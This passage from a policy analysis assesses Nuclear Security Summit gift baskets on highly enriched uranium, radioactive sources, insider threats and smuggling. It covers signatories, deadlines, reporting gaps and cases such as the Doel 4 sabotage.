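Summit diplomacy may still have hastened some of these removals through other channels. Ukraine's was a house gift, and Chile's came only weeks before the first meeting. But Austria, Libya, Serbia and Taiwan got rid of their HEU between 2009 and 2012 without taking part in the summits. They are four of the 12 places that Cann and colleagues list as cleared between 2009 and 2013. The United States, Russia and the IAEA generally helped to pack and ship the material.

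Removals continued after the Hague summit, again mostly outside the gift basket. Kazakhstan and Poland, for example, were not among its 12 signatories. Kazakhstan sent 10 kg of fresh HEU fuel to Russia in September 2014 and 36 kg of spent fuel in January 2015, leaving about 50 kg of research reactor fuel. Poland, which had begun its shipments in 2006, four years before the first summit, made its tenth in September 2014, returning 53 kg. It had made its own pledge to remove all its HEU in 2016.

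At best, the basket added recognition, since a government that had given up its HEU could announce it alongside 11 others. The signatories also told undecided governments that giving up the material would save them the cost of guarding it. Nobody has shown that the basket persuaded any particular state to give up its HEU.

The benefit of removal itself is much clearer. NTI points out that if Ukraine had kept its HEU, the sites holding it could have been caught in the war with Russia.

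The pace of removals later fell sharply. When specialists met in Oslo in March 2026, no country had eliminated the last of its civilian HEU for eight years. This may be partly because the summits ended, but the easier cases were also finished by then. NTI warns that American funding for such work is under growing pressure.

A removal from Venezuela ended the gap soon after the Oslo meeting. On 8 May 2026, NNSA announced that it had removed 13.5 kg of uranium enriched to just above 20% from a disused research reactor there. The US energy secretary had first discussed the removal on a visit in February, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *HEU removed from Venezuela* (2026), and specialists from the United Kingdom and the IAEA helped. NNSA says its team took out the material less than six weeks after first visiting the site. Venezuela had signed none of the four HEU baskets.

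### HEU minimisation, 2016

Before the last summit, some specialists wanted a much more ambitious pledge. NTI's *Crossing the Finish Line* proposed that the communiqué commit all participants to ending civilian HEU use when technically and economically feasible, instead of only minimising it. It also proposed that the three countries that had hosted summits draft a joint statement with a road map for ending this use.

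Norway led the basket that emerged, and 22 states signed it. The Nuclear Security Summit's *Gift Basket on Minimizing and Eliminating the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium* (2016) did name elimination as the ultimate aim, but gave no date for it. Its main undertakings were:

| Undertaking | Condition or deadline |
|---|---|
| Avoid HEU in new civilian facilities | "To the extent practicable" |
| Convert or shut down all civilian HEU reactors | As soon as economically and technically feasible |
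| Return civilian HEU to its country of origin, dispose of it or dilute it to LEU | Where feasible and where an alternative to HEU exists |
| Convert molybdenum-99 production entirely to LEU targets | Where technically possible, by 31 December 2017 |
| End trade in molybdenum-99 made with HEU | Subject to trade agreements, national law, producers' schedules and adequate supply |
| Limit exports of HEU | Only for needed medical isotopes, for facilities taking steps to convert, or for disposal |
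| Set up voluntary reporting through the IAEA | By 31 December 2016 |
| Hold an international conference to review progress | In 2018 |

The pledges on reactors and stocks would have reduced HEU the most, but they had the loosest conditions. A government could keep a reactor on HEU indefinitely by saying that conversion was not yet feasible. Only the pledges on isotope production, where conversion was already well advanced, and on reporting and meetings had firm dates.

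The choice of signatories also limited what the basket could achieve. Eight of the 22 had declared themselves free of HEU in 2014, and Indonesia had also removed all its stock, so the main obligation for these nine was not to start using HEU again. Russia, the largest civilian user, did not sign, and neither did Belgium, France or Germany, although the text endorsed the fuel project all three belonged to. Germany had been buying newly produced Russian HEU for its research reactor, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *More than twenty states commit to minimize HEU in civilian applications* (2017). The pledge did not cover military uses such as naval reactors.

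The signatories met the isotope deadline or came very close. The Dutch producer was the only major one in a signatory state that still needed to convert, and it finished around the end of 2017. Belgium had not agreed to this second deadline, so IRE's conversion in 2023 missed only the one set in 2012.

Norway sent the pledge to the IAEA on 30 January 2017, a month after the reporting system was due to be set up. The agency distributed it in February as INFCIRC/912, *Communication dated 30 January 2017 received from the Permanent Mission of Norway* (2017). This version had 21 signatories. Indonesia was missing, probably because it no longer had any HEU to report. Malaysia and Luxembourg joined in 2018, bringing the total to 23, and countries have been slow to join since.

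The circular came with a template for states to report their civilian HEU stocks, the amounts they had removed or diluted, and the reactors they had converted or shut down. They would send the first report by 1 May 2017 and update it every March.

More than 20 governments agreed to fill in a simple annual form, but only two appear to have done so, and both missed the first deadline. Norway reported in July 2019, more than two years late, and Australia followed in January 2020. The IAEA's list of additions to the circular includes no other national reports. The United Kingdom's missing report matters less because it already published its HEU stocks under INFCIRC/549, an older IAEA arrangement for reporting on plutonium.

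The two reports were also incomplete. Norway declared less than 1 kg of unirradiated HEU and about 3 kg of irradiated HEU, but left out the optional history of its stocks (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Norway submits first HEU declaration under INFCIRC/912*, 2019). Australia declared 2,726 g of uranium-235 in unirradiated HEU and 20 g in irradiated HEU, but did not give the total mass of uranium, so readers can't work out the material's enrichment level (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Australia's 2019 INFCIRC/912 HEU report*, 2020).

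Norway held the promised conference in Oslo in June 2018. In her opening speech as Norway's foreign minister, *Reducing Stocks of Highly Enriched Uranium*, Søreide (2018) counted close to 90 people from 27 countries. In remarks that NTI published, one speaker urged more states to sign up to INFCIRC/912. The conference was the third in a series of symposia on minimising HEU that Norway had started in 2006, so it might well have taken place without the gift basket. Norway and the IAEA held the fourth in March 2026, with about 70 participants from 20 countries.

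*Nuclear Nonproliferation via HEU Minimization* (2025), a conference paper, credits the United States with leading the conversion of more than 70 research reactors since the 1970s, but warns that the country now risks undermining that progress by using large amounts of HEU itself. If those uses included new civilian facilities, the United States would have to argue, as the 2016 pledge allows, that avoiding HEU was not practicable.

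Norway, the lead state, is still dealing with its own HEU. In a joint statement carried by Nuclear Engineering International, Norway's foreign ministry and the NNSA said they intended to start diluting a stock of mixed HEU and thorium in Norway before the end of 2024. In 2026, Norway told the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it was still working with the United States to reduce its holdings.

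## Radioactive sources: a pledge with a deadline

Terrorists could use the radioactive sources in hospitals and factories to contaminate part of a city, though not to make a nuclear weapon. As Bieniawski, Iliopulos and Nalabandian point out in *Radiological Security Progress Report* (2016), a study for NTI, more than 100 countries had dangerous sources, at thousands of sites, while fewer than 25 had HEU. Groups of states issued a gift basket on radioactive sources at each of the last three summits, but only the one in 2014 had a deadline.

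### What the sources are for and what a dirty bomb would do

A radioactive source is a small amount of radioactive material, usually sealed in a capsule, that is used for the radiation it gives off. The table shows four common types. The curie is a unit of radioactivity, and the half-life is the time half of the material takes to decay.

| Material | Typical use | Typical activity (curies) | Half-life | Form |
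|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt-60 | Treating tumours | Thousands | 5.3 years | Hard metal |
| Caesium-137 | Irradiating blood before transfusion | Thousands | 30.1 years | Salt powder |
| Iridium-192 | Checking materials for flaws | About 100 | 74 days | Hard metal |
| Americium-241 with beryllium | Studying the rock around a borehole | About 10 | 432 years | Oxide and metal mixture |

Industrial plants also use cobalt-60, mostly to sterilise single-use medical devices, according to WINS and the International Irradiation Association's *Security of Radioactive Sources Used in Industrial Radiation Processing* (2025). Germany alone had about 100,000 sealed sources in 2012, of which 7,000 were highly active. The IAEA sorts sources into five categories by danger. Category 1, the most dangerous, includes the sources in blood irradiators and many cancer therapy machines.

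A dirty bomb is a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. It causes no nuclear explosion, and Holgate thinks it would be unlikely to kill people, but it would spread panic and cost billions of dollars to clean up. The authorities might have to demolish buildings and keep people out of an area for years.

A 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, gives some idea of the damage. A private clinic moved and left behind a caesium therapy machine without telling the licensing authority. Two people hoping to sell the machine for scrap broke open the capsule, and the salt inside spread easily. A junkyard owner noticed some pieces glowed blue, and several families ended up with fragments the size of rice grains. At least four people died. Officials checked more than 112,000 people for contamination, and the damage came to about $36 million.

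Radioactive sources are hard to guard because most belong to hospitals, universities and companies, whose buildings may be open to the public. Governments usually keep nuclear material, by contrast, in their own secure facilities. Disposal is expensive, so some owners abandon sources they no longer need. Specialists call these "orphan" sources.

### A voluntary code

The main international standard is the IAEA's Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources, which is not legally binding. A government that supports the Code notifies the agency and submits a statement every three years on how it is applying the Code. By March 2016, 130 of the IAEA's 168 members had made this commitment. Bieniawski and colleagues found that many of them had not fully carried it out, and the Code set no date for securing any source.

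Holgate attributes the general lack of binding rules on nuclear security to the long-standing view that it is each state's responsibility. But governments accepted a treaty on the physical protection of nuclear material, so that view can't fully explain the lack of binding rules for radioactive sources. Sources probably received less attention because a dirty bomb would do much less harm than a nuclear bomb. They are also harder to regulate because they cross borders often and in small quantities. A separate treaty against nuclear terrorism urges its parties to make every effort to protect radioactive material, but it leaves the detailed standards to the IAEA's voluntary guidance.

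### The German paper of 2012 and the American pledge of 2014

The first basket, Germany's *Security of radioactive sources* (2012), reads more like a policy paper than a pledge. Germany and 23 co-sponsors described how people use radioactive sources, why the sources are vulnerable and which international instruments apply. They then listed what states "should" do, such as set up national registers of high-activity sources and quickly exchange information about orphan sources. For sources at the end of their useful life, they suggested that users lease sources instead of buying them, or that suppliers be obliged to take them back. They set no deadlines. Appendices described how individual countries approached the problem.

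The United States led the next basket. In the White House's *Statement on Enhancing Radiological Security*, 23 states declared their intent "to secure IAEA Category 1 radioactive sources within their territory by 2016". They would do so consistently with the Code and would also consider two sets of IAEA recommendations, one on radioactive material and one on material outside regulatory control. They promised to give particular attention to six activities:

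1. Support a regulator that is effectively independent and has the authority to enforce security at sites.
2. Manage sources throughout their lives, with import and export controls, secure storage, a national registry, and plans for disused and orphan sources.
3. Plan how to find and secure sources outside regulatory control, and how to notify neighbouring countries and the IAEA's incident database.
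4. Assess the domestic threat and develop a national response plan, with periodic exercises.
5. Protect individual sites through physical barriers, procedures, training, testing, maintenance and checks on the trustworthiness of staff.
6. Respond rapidly to any actual or attempted unauthorised access, again with periodic exercises.

The signatories said they "may consider" five further practices: access controls that require more than one proof of identity, alarms and video links to a central monitoring station, barriers that delay intruders until help arrives, joint planning with outside response forces, and regulation covering transport, possession and disposal.

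The pledge was much more specific than the German paper, but it did not define "secure" in measurable terms. A government could decide for itself whether its hospitals' locks, alarms and staff checks were good enough. The text required no inspections or reporting. "By 2016" was also ambiguous, since it could mean before the year began. The US government and Bieniawski and colleagues both took it to mean the end of the year, which was nine months after the last summit, so the leaders never had to meet at a summit after the deadline had passed.

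### Who left and who joined

Nine states that co-sponsored the 2012 paper did not sign the stricter 2014 text: Finland, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Poland, Singapore, Spain, Switzerland and Thailand. Cann and colleagues list nine newcomers: the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, the Netherlands, Lithuania, Turkey, Armenia, Georgia and Algeria. They include Germany by mistake, since their own report says it led the 2012 basket, and its name is on both texts. The other eight and the 15 states that signed both times make up the 23 signatories of the 2014 text.

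The third basket, from 2016, offers some support for the idea that the deadline deterred some states. It had no deadline, and seven of the nine states that had left signed it. Malaysia joined in 2018, leaving Indonesia as the only one of the nine outside. But the 2016 text also dealt with different matters, and seven states that had accepted the deadline did not sign it: Algeria, Armenia, Georgia, Japan, New Zealand, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Twelve states signed all three baskets.

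### Whether the signatories met the deadline

The main evidence comes from Bieniawski and colleagues, who reported in March 2016 that 22 of the 23 states "have met or will meet" the commitment by the end of the year. The remaining state, the Czech Republic, was still working on it. Bieniawski and colleagues did not say how many of the 22 had already finished, so the figure was partly a forecast, and no one seems to have done a later count to check whether it came true.

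The information on progress came mainly from governments, through a questionnaire, summit documents and reports to the IAEA. Governments had reason to present their progress favourably, and outsiders could do little to check their claims because how a hospital protects its radioactive sources is often confidential.

The more detailed answers were less impressive than the headline figure:

| Measure | States out of 23 |
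|---|---|
| Had secured Category 1 sources or expected to by the end of 2016 | 22 |
| Had a national strategy for orphan and vulnerable sources | 19 |
| Had a plan for notifying neighbouring countries | 18 |
| Had assessed the domestic threat and had a plan for responding to unauthorised access | 18 |
| Had arrangements to help other states find and recover lost or stolen material | 16 |

Five states therefore lacked a threat assessment, a response plan or both, although the signatories had promised to give these particular attention. Even if the Czech Republic was one of them, the other four counted as being on schedule. They may have put the missing measures in place by December. If not, they must have thought that a source could be secure without a national plan for responding to an attempted theft.

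According to the White House's *Highlights from National Progress Reports* (2016), eighteen summit states said they had taken steps to secure sources since The Hague. Among the signatories of the 2014 pledge, South Korea had created a legal framework for protecting Category 1 and 2 sources, New Zealand had passed a new radiation safety law, and Germany had set up a central register of high-activity sources. Japan was about to issue a report on bringing its security into line with IAEA guidelines. The summaries for Italy and Turkey mention no work on sources, but they are only highlights and could easily have left something out.

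Norway had one of the clearest results. Its government required hospitals to phase out caesium blood irradiators by 2015. Thirteen went back to their manufacturer in Canada, and X-ray machines replaced them. Norway's prime minister, Solberg, said in *National Statement* at the last summit, "These are no longer a security concern." Removing the caesium was more than the pledge required, and outsiders can verify it far more easily than a claim of improved security.

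Norway and the United States also asked the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS), which trains security managers and publishes guidance, to run a workshop on how signatories were carrying out the pledge. Norway hosted it in January 2016, and 47 people from 17 countries attended. *Radiological Security* (2016), by WINS and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, announced another workshop on the basket for that September in Berlin, after the last summit but before the deadline.

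### What the United States did at home

The United States budgeted $68 million in fiscal year 2015 towards securing all its domestic Category 1 material by the end of 2016. According to the White House's *United States National Progress Report* (2016), the operators of 82% of the buildings containing such sources had volunteered to adopt extra practices published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

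That figure counts operators who had agreed to act, some of whom may not have finished, or even started, so it does not measure whether the United States met its pledge. The remaining 18% of buildings were not necessarily insecure, because the practices went beyond existing federal security requirements and the 2014 text treated such additional measures as optional. The figure does show how much the government relied on private owners to carry out its pledge. The European governments that had promised to convert isotope production also depended on other organisations to do it.

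By March 2016 the American government had also recovered more than 51,000 unwanted sources within the country, nearly 13,000 of them since the Hague summit. It planned to work with industry to replace 34 caesium blood irradiators by 2020 with machines that use no radioactive material.

### How much of this was new

It is hard to establish what the pledge added because its signatories had accepted most of the substance elsewhere. All 23 had registered their support for the Code by September 2014, six months after they signed the pledge. Cann and colleagues note that the IAEA does not publish the dates of these notifications, so a few could have come after the summit. Five signatories had not yet notified the agency that they supported the Code's supplementary guidance on imports and exports: Germany, Hungary, Italy, Morocco and the Netherlands.

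For states that already supported the Code, the pledge added a deadline and a list of priorities, which could help officials seeking money or a change in the law. The American budget is the best evidence of this effect, because it had the same goal and deadline as the pledge. But the United States wrote the pledge and may have chosen a deadline that its own programme could meet.

Other governments that expected to meet the deadline had little reason not to sign, and those that doubted they would meet it could stay out, as nine of the earlier signatories did. A high completion rate among volunteers is therefore weak evidence that the pledge influenced them, as with the house gifts of 2010.

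Some states that had not signed the pledge in 2014 were doing similar work. With the IAEA's help, Pakistan was upgrading security at all its nuclear medical centres that had Category 1 sources. The Philippines and Chile were strengthening protection at hospitals or other sites with American help, and France was taking back French-made sources from countries that asked. The United States, which had signed, said it had improved security at 115 buildings in 34 countries since the Hague summit. At least 12 of those countries were not signatories, since only 22 other states had signed.

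The American recovery programme also began long before the basket, and about three-quarters of the domestic sources it had recovered by 2016 were recovered before the Hague summit. Norway replaced its blood irradiators gradually, so it may have started earlier too. The pledge may have sped up work in some signatory states, but the evidence does not show that the pledge started much of that work.

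The pledge also covered only a small part of the problem. 43% of the summit states and 14% of the IAEA's members signed it. Many countries with weak regulators, where owners are most likely to lose track of a source, had never been invited to a summit.

### The French statement of 2016

France had signed neither of the earlier baskets, but it led the third. The idea seems to have come from a smaller group. In September 2014, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States promised to work with the IAEA on a "roadmap of actions" covering the international framework, alternatives to high-activity sources and cooperation among the countries that supply those sources. The third basket, issued in Washington, covered the same three areas.

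Twenty-eight states and the international police organisation INTERPOL signed the *Joint Statement on Strengthening the Security of High Activity Sealed Radioactive Sources* (IAEA, 2017). Nine of its 11 undertakings are to encourage somebody to do something. For example, signatories would encourage the IAEA to look for gaps in the existing rules, and encourage governments and the agency to support research on alternatives to such sources. The other two are to promote safe storage and disposal, and to help states that lack the resources to deal with old sources.

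None of this had a deadline, and the signatories did not mention the one they had set in 2014, which was only nine months away. They called replacing the sources "a long-term non-prescriptive objective" and added that nothing in the text should limit a state's right to choose its own technology. They also left the definition of "high-activity" to depend on the forum and the topic.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* (2016) nevertheless called the statement a valuable follow-up and cited the development of binding standards as one of its signatories' pledges. The statement's text does not support that description, because it refers to further IAEA "guidance and recommendations", which would be voluntary like the Code itself.

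The statement did give more attention to replacing radioactive sources with alternatives and to disposing of disused sources, which the 2014 signatories had dealt with only as one item in a long list. Replacing a source removes the risk of theft permanently, whereas guards and alarms need money every year. These changes depend on manufacturers, hospitals and disposal sites, so a single deadline for 28 countries might not have been realistic. But the signatories could have set dates for smaller steps, such as publishing a national plan for replacing caesium irradiators.

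They did promise to use the Code's existing review process to report periodically on their progress, so governments had no extra form to fill in. The HEU basket of the same year had a separate reporting template, which drew only two responses.

### Since the last summit

The IAEA distributed the French statement in January 2017 as INFCIRC/910. The IAEA's page for the circular, *Communication Dated 30 December 2016 Received from the Permanent Mission of France*, shows that Malaysia, Slovenia and Luxembourg joined in 2018. They brought the number of states to 31.

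Specialists were still meeting in January 2018, when 50 delegates from 15 countries and four international organisations attended a workshop in Stockholm on securing sources, held by the Swedish radiation regulator and WINS. But Holgate wrote that year that political momentum had slowed, and that working-level officials often seemed to have forgotten what their leaders had promised.

Outside monitoring broadened with the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI Nuclear Security Index* (2020), which included a separate assessment of how 175 countries and Taiwan protected their radioactive sources. That was far more countries than had signed any of the baskets, but the assessment did not score or rank them, so it gave no simple measure of whether signatories had done better than other states.

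Governments and industry were still working on some of the same practical problems a decade after the Hague summit. In 2024 the United States and the European Commission issued a joint statement calling for stronger security (*US, EC bodies call for enhanced security of radioactive sources*, World Nuclear News, 2024). They stressed that sites depend on local police to respond to an attempted theft and need to plan that response with them, much as the 2014 signatories had suggested among their optional practices. In 2025 WINS and the International Irradiation Association, a trade body, published their guide for operators of industrial cobalt-60 plants.

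## Insider threats: a pledge of the last summit

Locks, alarms and police protect much less against insiders than against thieves who have to break in. The IAEA's definition of insiders, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2016) repeats, covers people with authorised access who could steal nuclear material or sabotage a site, or help an outsider do so. The United States sponsored a gift basket on insiders at the 2016 summit, and 27 states signed it. The signatories set no deadline and knew their leaders would not meet again to discuss it, but the basket has outlasted most others.

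### The sabotage at Doel 4

On 5 August 2014, somebody at the Doel nuclear power plant near Antwerp opened a valve by hand and drained the oil from the fourth reactor's steam turbine. The valve was there so that staff could quickly move 65,000 litres of oil to a separate tank in a fire, but there was no fire and nobody had ordered it opened. Without lubrication the turbine seized up, and the reactor shut down automatically. Within a week, Belgian regulators thought a worker had probably done it deliberately, according to World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014).

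The saboteur had also turned round the sign on the valve so that it still showed "closed". The turbine was in the non-nuclear part of the plant, and the sabotage did not affect the reactor itself, but the Belgian broadcaster BRF put the cost of repairs and lost production at almost €140 million. The plant's operator, Electrabel, says in *Doel 4* that 600 people worked on the repairs and that the reactor restarted on 19 December.

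Investigators concluded that the saboteur was an employee or subcontractor with a legitimate reason to be in the area, according to The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion*. They never identified the person because no camera covered the valve and the plant's badge system did not match access rights closely to each person's job, which left too many possible suspects. The authorities closed the case in 2022.

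The motive is unknown too. Alex Polfliet, an energy specialist who wrote a book about the case, points out that two Doel employees had left for Syria in 2012 to join Islamic State. But nobody claimed responsibility for the sabotage, and investigators did not rule out a worker with a grudge against management.

### Why guards and fences are not enough

A fence does not stop an insider like the Doel saboteur, who had permission to enter. Insiders also know how a site works. Camp and Williams point out in *Preliminary Results from a Comparative Analysis of Counterintelligence and Insider Threat Mitigation* that insiders have time to choose a target and test its protection, and that colleagues are less likely to suspect them.

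Theft follows the same pattern. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, found that insiders had carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the other cases, someone took bulk material without anyone noticing it was missing, which also suggests an insider. In one of the first well-documented thefts, in 1992, Leonid Smirnov took 1.5 kg of 90% enriched uranium from a plant in Podolsk, Russia, where he had been a trusted employee for many years.

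Hiring more guards may not help, because guards are insiders themselves. In one database of thefts from guarded non-nuclear sites, guards committed 41% of the insider thefts. Background checks also have limits. Some people turn to crime only after years in a job, and criminals can force an honest employee to help them.

After the sabotage, Doel introduced a rule requiring at least two people to be present in strategic areas. Such a rule makes it harder to act alone and unseen, but it can fail. The Northern Bank in Northern Ireland had a vault that only two managers working together could open. In 2004, thieves kidnapped the families of two managers and got away with £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with taking part, and he was acquitted. A site therefore needs several measures, including some that reveal a theft quickly if the others fail.

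### What the signatories promised

The signatories made two promises. They "commit to supporting" the IAEA in creating an advanced training course for practitioners, to follow its existing basic one. They also "will implement measures to mitigate insider risks", through actions that "may include one or more" of six listed items. These quotations come from the IAEA's *Joint Statement on Mitigating Insider Threats* (2024), which reissues the text with some additions.

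Most of the list concerns three kinds of measure:

- **Trustworthiness programmes** can include background checks, drug and alcohol tests, and medical and psychological tests. They can also give staff a way to report their own problems without blame, and help for those under stress.
- **Material accounting and control** means keeping track of how much nuclear material a site has and where it is, so that a loss shows up. It is the main defence against someone who takes a little at a time.
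- **Protective procedures** include two-person rules, limits on access, and set steps for moving material.

The word "will" is firmer than the language of many baskets, but "one or more" makes the promise much weaker, since a government could keep it with a single item. The table groups the operative words by whether an outsider could check the result.

| Operative words | What they apply to | Could an outsider check? |
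|---|---|---|
| "commit to supporting" | The advanced IAEA course | Yes, whether the course takes place, though not always what each state contributed |
| "developing and implementing" | A national policy on insiders | Only the policy itself, if the government publishes it |
| "developing or maintaining" | Regulation that focuses on outcomes | Hardly, since an existing system counts |
| "taking specific steps to facilitate" | Information-sharing among site security, personnel departments, police and intelligence | No |
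| "establishing or strengthening" | Material accounting and control | The regulations, but not the records at a site |
| "establishing" | Protection against insiders, and trustworthiness programmes | Legal requirements, but not daily practice |

The course is the easiest promise to check but has the least direct effect on whether a theft succeeds. The most effective measures are inside nuclear sites, where usually only the operator and the national regulator can see how well they work.

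### New signatories, a course and a guide

The United States sent the statement to the IAEA in December 2016, and the agency distributed it on 9 January 2017 as INFCIRC/908. The IAEA's *Joint Statement on Mitigating Insider Threats* (2017) names the 27 original governments and INTERPOL.

Nine more states joined after the summit, raising the total by a third to 36. The 2016 baskets on HEU and radioactive sources gained only two or three states each. The IAEA's *Communication Dated 22 December 2016 Received From the Permanent Mission* lists eight of the nine: Malaysia in 2018, Ukraine in 2019, France and Slovenia in 2020, Switzerland in 2021, Slovakia in 2023, and Lithuania and Paraguay in 2024. Poland was the ninth, according to the IAEA's *Communication dated 4 July 2024 received from the Permanent Mission* (2024).

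To join, a government only has to inform the American mission in Vienna and send the IAEA a diplomatic note. Some of the new signatories did have plans, however. Slovenia said in *Know Your Insiders* (2021), a newsletter from the Advancing INFCIRC/908 International Working Group, that it aimed to cover insiders in its physical protection plans and national exercises. By August 2024, Russia, where Smirnov stole his uranium, had not joined, and neither had China, India or Pakistan.

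About 40 people from several countries attended a pilot of the promised course in July 2019 at Sandia National Laboratories in Albuquerque, New Mexico. The first full course was due there in September 2020, but the organisers cancelled it because of the pandemic. Belgium then planned to host one in autumn 2021. When the signatories revised their statement in 2024, they did not include the course in their list of achievements since the summit, and they left unchanged their promise that they would help develop it.

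The IAEA also updated its guidance in 2020, when *Preventive and Protective Measures Against Insider Threats* replaced a guide from 2008. The new edition applies to every type of nuclear facility. The basket may not have prompted the revision, although the White House had described it as a call to strengthen IAEA guidelines. The IAEA said it revised the guide to bring it into line with its newer publications and to add detail based on experience with the old one. A 12-year-old guide might well have been due for revision anyway.

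### The working group

The basket's clearest result is a working group that nobody had promised in 2016. American and Belgian officials held a symposium on insider threats in Brussels in March 2019, and one outcome was a plan for a permanent group. They announced it at an IAEA conference in February 2020. According to *Advancing INFCIRC/908* (De Laet and Noonan, 2021), the United States and Belgium co-chair the group, ten signatories sit on a steering committee, and five specialist subgroups cover national policy, security culture, cyber security, trustworthiness, and physical protection.

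Those specialists have drafted guidelines, along with exercises that sites can use to assess their preparedness. Practitioners met for a workshop at Sandia in September 2023. A second symposium in Brussels in March 2024 drew more than 200 people from 65 countries, according to NNSA (2024). The pledge had 34 signatory states at the time, so at least 31 of the countries represented had not joined it.

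The group then tried to extend the pledge itself. In NNSA's *The U.S. and Belgium advance insider threat mitigation at IAEA conference* (2024), the agency reported that officials had announced a revised statement that May. States that accepted the additions promised to do at least one of three things:

- attend, support or host a regional event on insider threats;
- use or help develop the group's materials, and report the results to the steering committee;
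- present their own experience at a regional or international event.

An outsider can check all three additions more easily than most items on the original list, but they are much less demanding. A government could meet its new commitment by sending an official to a meeting. Even so, only 15 states and INTERPOL endorsed the additions. The United Kingdom, France, Japan and South Korea were among those that did not.

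*Assessing the Status of Insider Threat Mitigation at Nuclear and Radiological Facilities* (Christian and McLaughlin, 2024) reviews the workshops, symposiums and guidelines from the first eight years of the pledge. These show that specialists from many countries are still working together, but not that an insider would now find it harder to steal material in a signatory state.

Work has continued since. *Advancing INFCIRC/908 Insider Threat Mitigation International Working Group* (Noonan, Landers and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan of activities for 2025 to 2027, with the steering committee responsible for tracking progress. American laboratories were still producing practical advice in 2025, such as Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Capability Building Progression of an Insider Threat Mitigation Program*, which covers research reactors.

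### No summit at which to report

In a foreword to the *Nuclear Security Briefing Book* (Barrow, Bowen and colleagues, 2022), Holgate writes that the summits worked partly because states expected to report back at the next one, and that leaders have created no substitute since 2016. Davenport also credits self-reporting at each summit with part of their success. The insider threat basket had no later summit to report to, and it did not set a reporting requirement of its own, although the leaders of some earlier baskets had set one for theirs.

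Governments expected the Nuclear Security Contact Group to fill part of the gap. In its founding statement (Obama administration, 2016), members included the gift baskets in the group's work and said the group could recommend further summits to their leaders. No summit followed, and *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities* (Holgate, 2025) calls the group "moribund".

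The insider working group provided a lower-level substitute. Its steering committee wanted a symposium about every three years, to fit in with the IAEA's conferences on nuclear security, but the pandemic intervened and the first two were five years apart. Attendees are mostly regulators, site managers and researchers. They can teach each other a great deal, but few of them could embarrass a government that had done nothing, or find money for one that wanted to do more.

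Most of the 11 information circulars that came out of the summits are now dormant, according to Holgate, with the exception of INFCIRC/908, the insider pledge. No new state had joined any of the others in the previous five years. The insider pledge likely stayed active because it had staff and money behind it. American national laboratories ran the pilot course, hosted the workshop and wrote the work plan. Belgium had its own reasons to share the work after the recent incident at Doel. The pledge's wording can't explain the difference, because the HEU basket had firmer dates and a reporting form, yet only two states filled in the form.

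This also makes the group vulnerable. In June 2025 Holgate described American budgets for international nuclear security work as "in a nosedive", and most other countries were cutting theirs too. If the laboratories lost their funding, the pledge would not oblige another signatory to take over.

### Secrecy

A government has good reasons not to publish the details of its measures against insider threats. Describing how a plant vets its staff, or which rooms one person may enter alone, would help anyone trying to get round the rules. Vetting files also contain medical and criminal records that employees are entitled to keep private. Any pledge on staff vetting at AI developers would face the same limits on disclosure.

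Camp and Williams note that sites may also keep quiet about incidents to avoid embarrassment and a loss of public confidence. Bunn and Sagan contrast this with nuclear safety, where operators routinely share reports of accidents and near misses through international bodies. They found nothing comparable for security, so a manager in one country may never hear about a failure in another.

The signatories did not promise to publish anything, though they could have published some information at little risk, such as whether their laws require trustworthiness checks or how many of their sites had tested their defences against insiders.

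Belgium's nuclear regulator announced stricter measures for all the country's nuclear power stations in 2014, according to The Brussels Times' *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations*. Electrabel added cameras and locks at Doel and tightened access. This response to the sabotage began more than a year before Belgium signed the pledge, so the pledge can't have caused it. Outsiders know this only because the sabotage shut down a large reactor and became public. For most of the other signatory states, they have no such record from which to judge what the pledge changed.

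## Smuggling and information security: pledges that reported results

Two earlier gift baskets left a fuller record of what their signatories did. Jordan led one on nuclear smuggling at each of the last three summits, and the United Kingdom led one on information security in 2012 and 2014. Davenport counts both among the most successful baskets and thinks that publishing each state's actions helped cause them. The published lists are detailed enough to test that explanation but support it only weakly.

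### Jordan's lists of who had done what

Someone who steals uranium from a plant still has to find a buyer and may have to cross a border. The smuggling basket dealt with that stage. It covered investigating smuggling networks, detecting stray material, tracing it to its source and prosecuting the people involved. Nineteen states signed it in 2012, and the Netherlands became the 20th in 2014.

Unusually, the White House's *Statement of Activity and Cooperation to Counter Nuclear Smuggling* (2012) names, for several kinds of action, the states that have already taken it and those that promise to do so before the next summit. As Cann and colleagues describe it, the 2014 statement followed the same pattern. The table shows the number of states named, and a dash means that neither source gives a list.

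| Action | Done by 2012 | Promised for 2014 | Done by 2014 | Promised for 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build national capacity, such as detection and investigation | 19 | 16 | 20 | – |
| Introduce new laws, regulations, guidance or policies | 16 | 14 | 17 | 15 (to review existing ones) |
| Share information on cases with partner countries | 18 | – | 18 | – |
| Give resources or lessons to capacity-building projects | 1 named donor | 14 | 2 named donors | 14 |
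| Hold detailed workshops | – | – | 11 | 11 |

In the row on laws, Jordan, Canada and Japan were the only signatories that had not yet acted in 2012. Fourteen states, including Jordan and Canada but not Japan, promised new laws, regulations, guidance or policies by 2014. Two years later, Jordan was listed among the states that had acted, but Canada was not.

One of the states that made the promise appears to have kept it and one to have missed it, but the 2014 list doesn't show whether the other 12 kept it. They were already on the first list, and the 2014 list covers everything since the summits began, so a state that passed a law in 2011 and did nothing afterward would still be on it. Davenport describes the reports as covering the period since the previous summit, which would mean the 12 had acted since making the promise. In Cann and colleagues' account, though, only the list of workshops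 starts in 2012.

Canada may also have kept its promise. Cann and colleagues list it among the states that took steps to bring their laws into line with international norms and ratify treaties, and it ratified the convention against nuclear terrorism in November 2013. The organisers may not have counted this as a smuggling measure, or Canada may not have reported it.

The 2014 pledge was weaker. The same 14 states, joined by the Netherlands, promised to review their existing laws and policies, which they could do without changing any of them.

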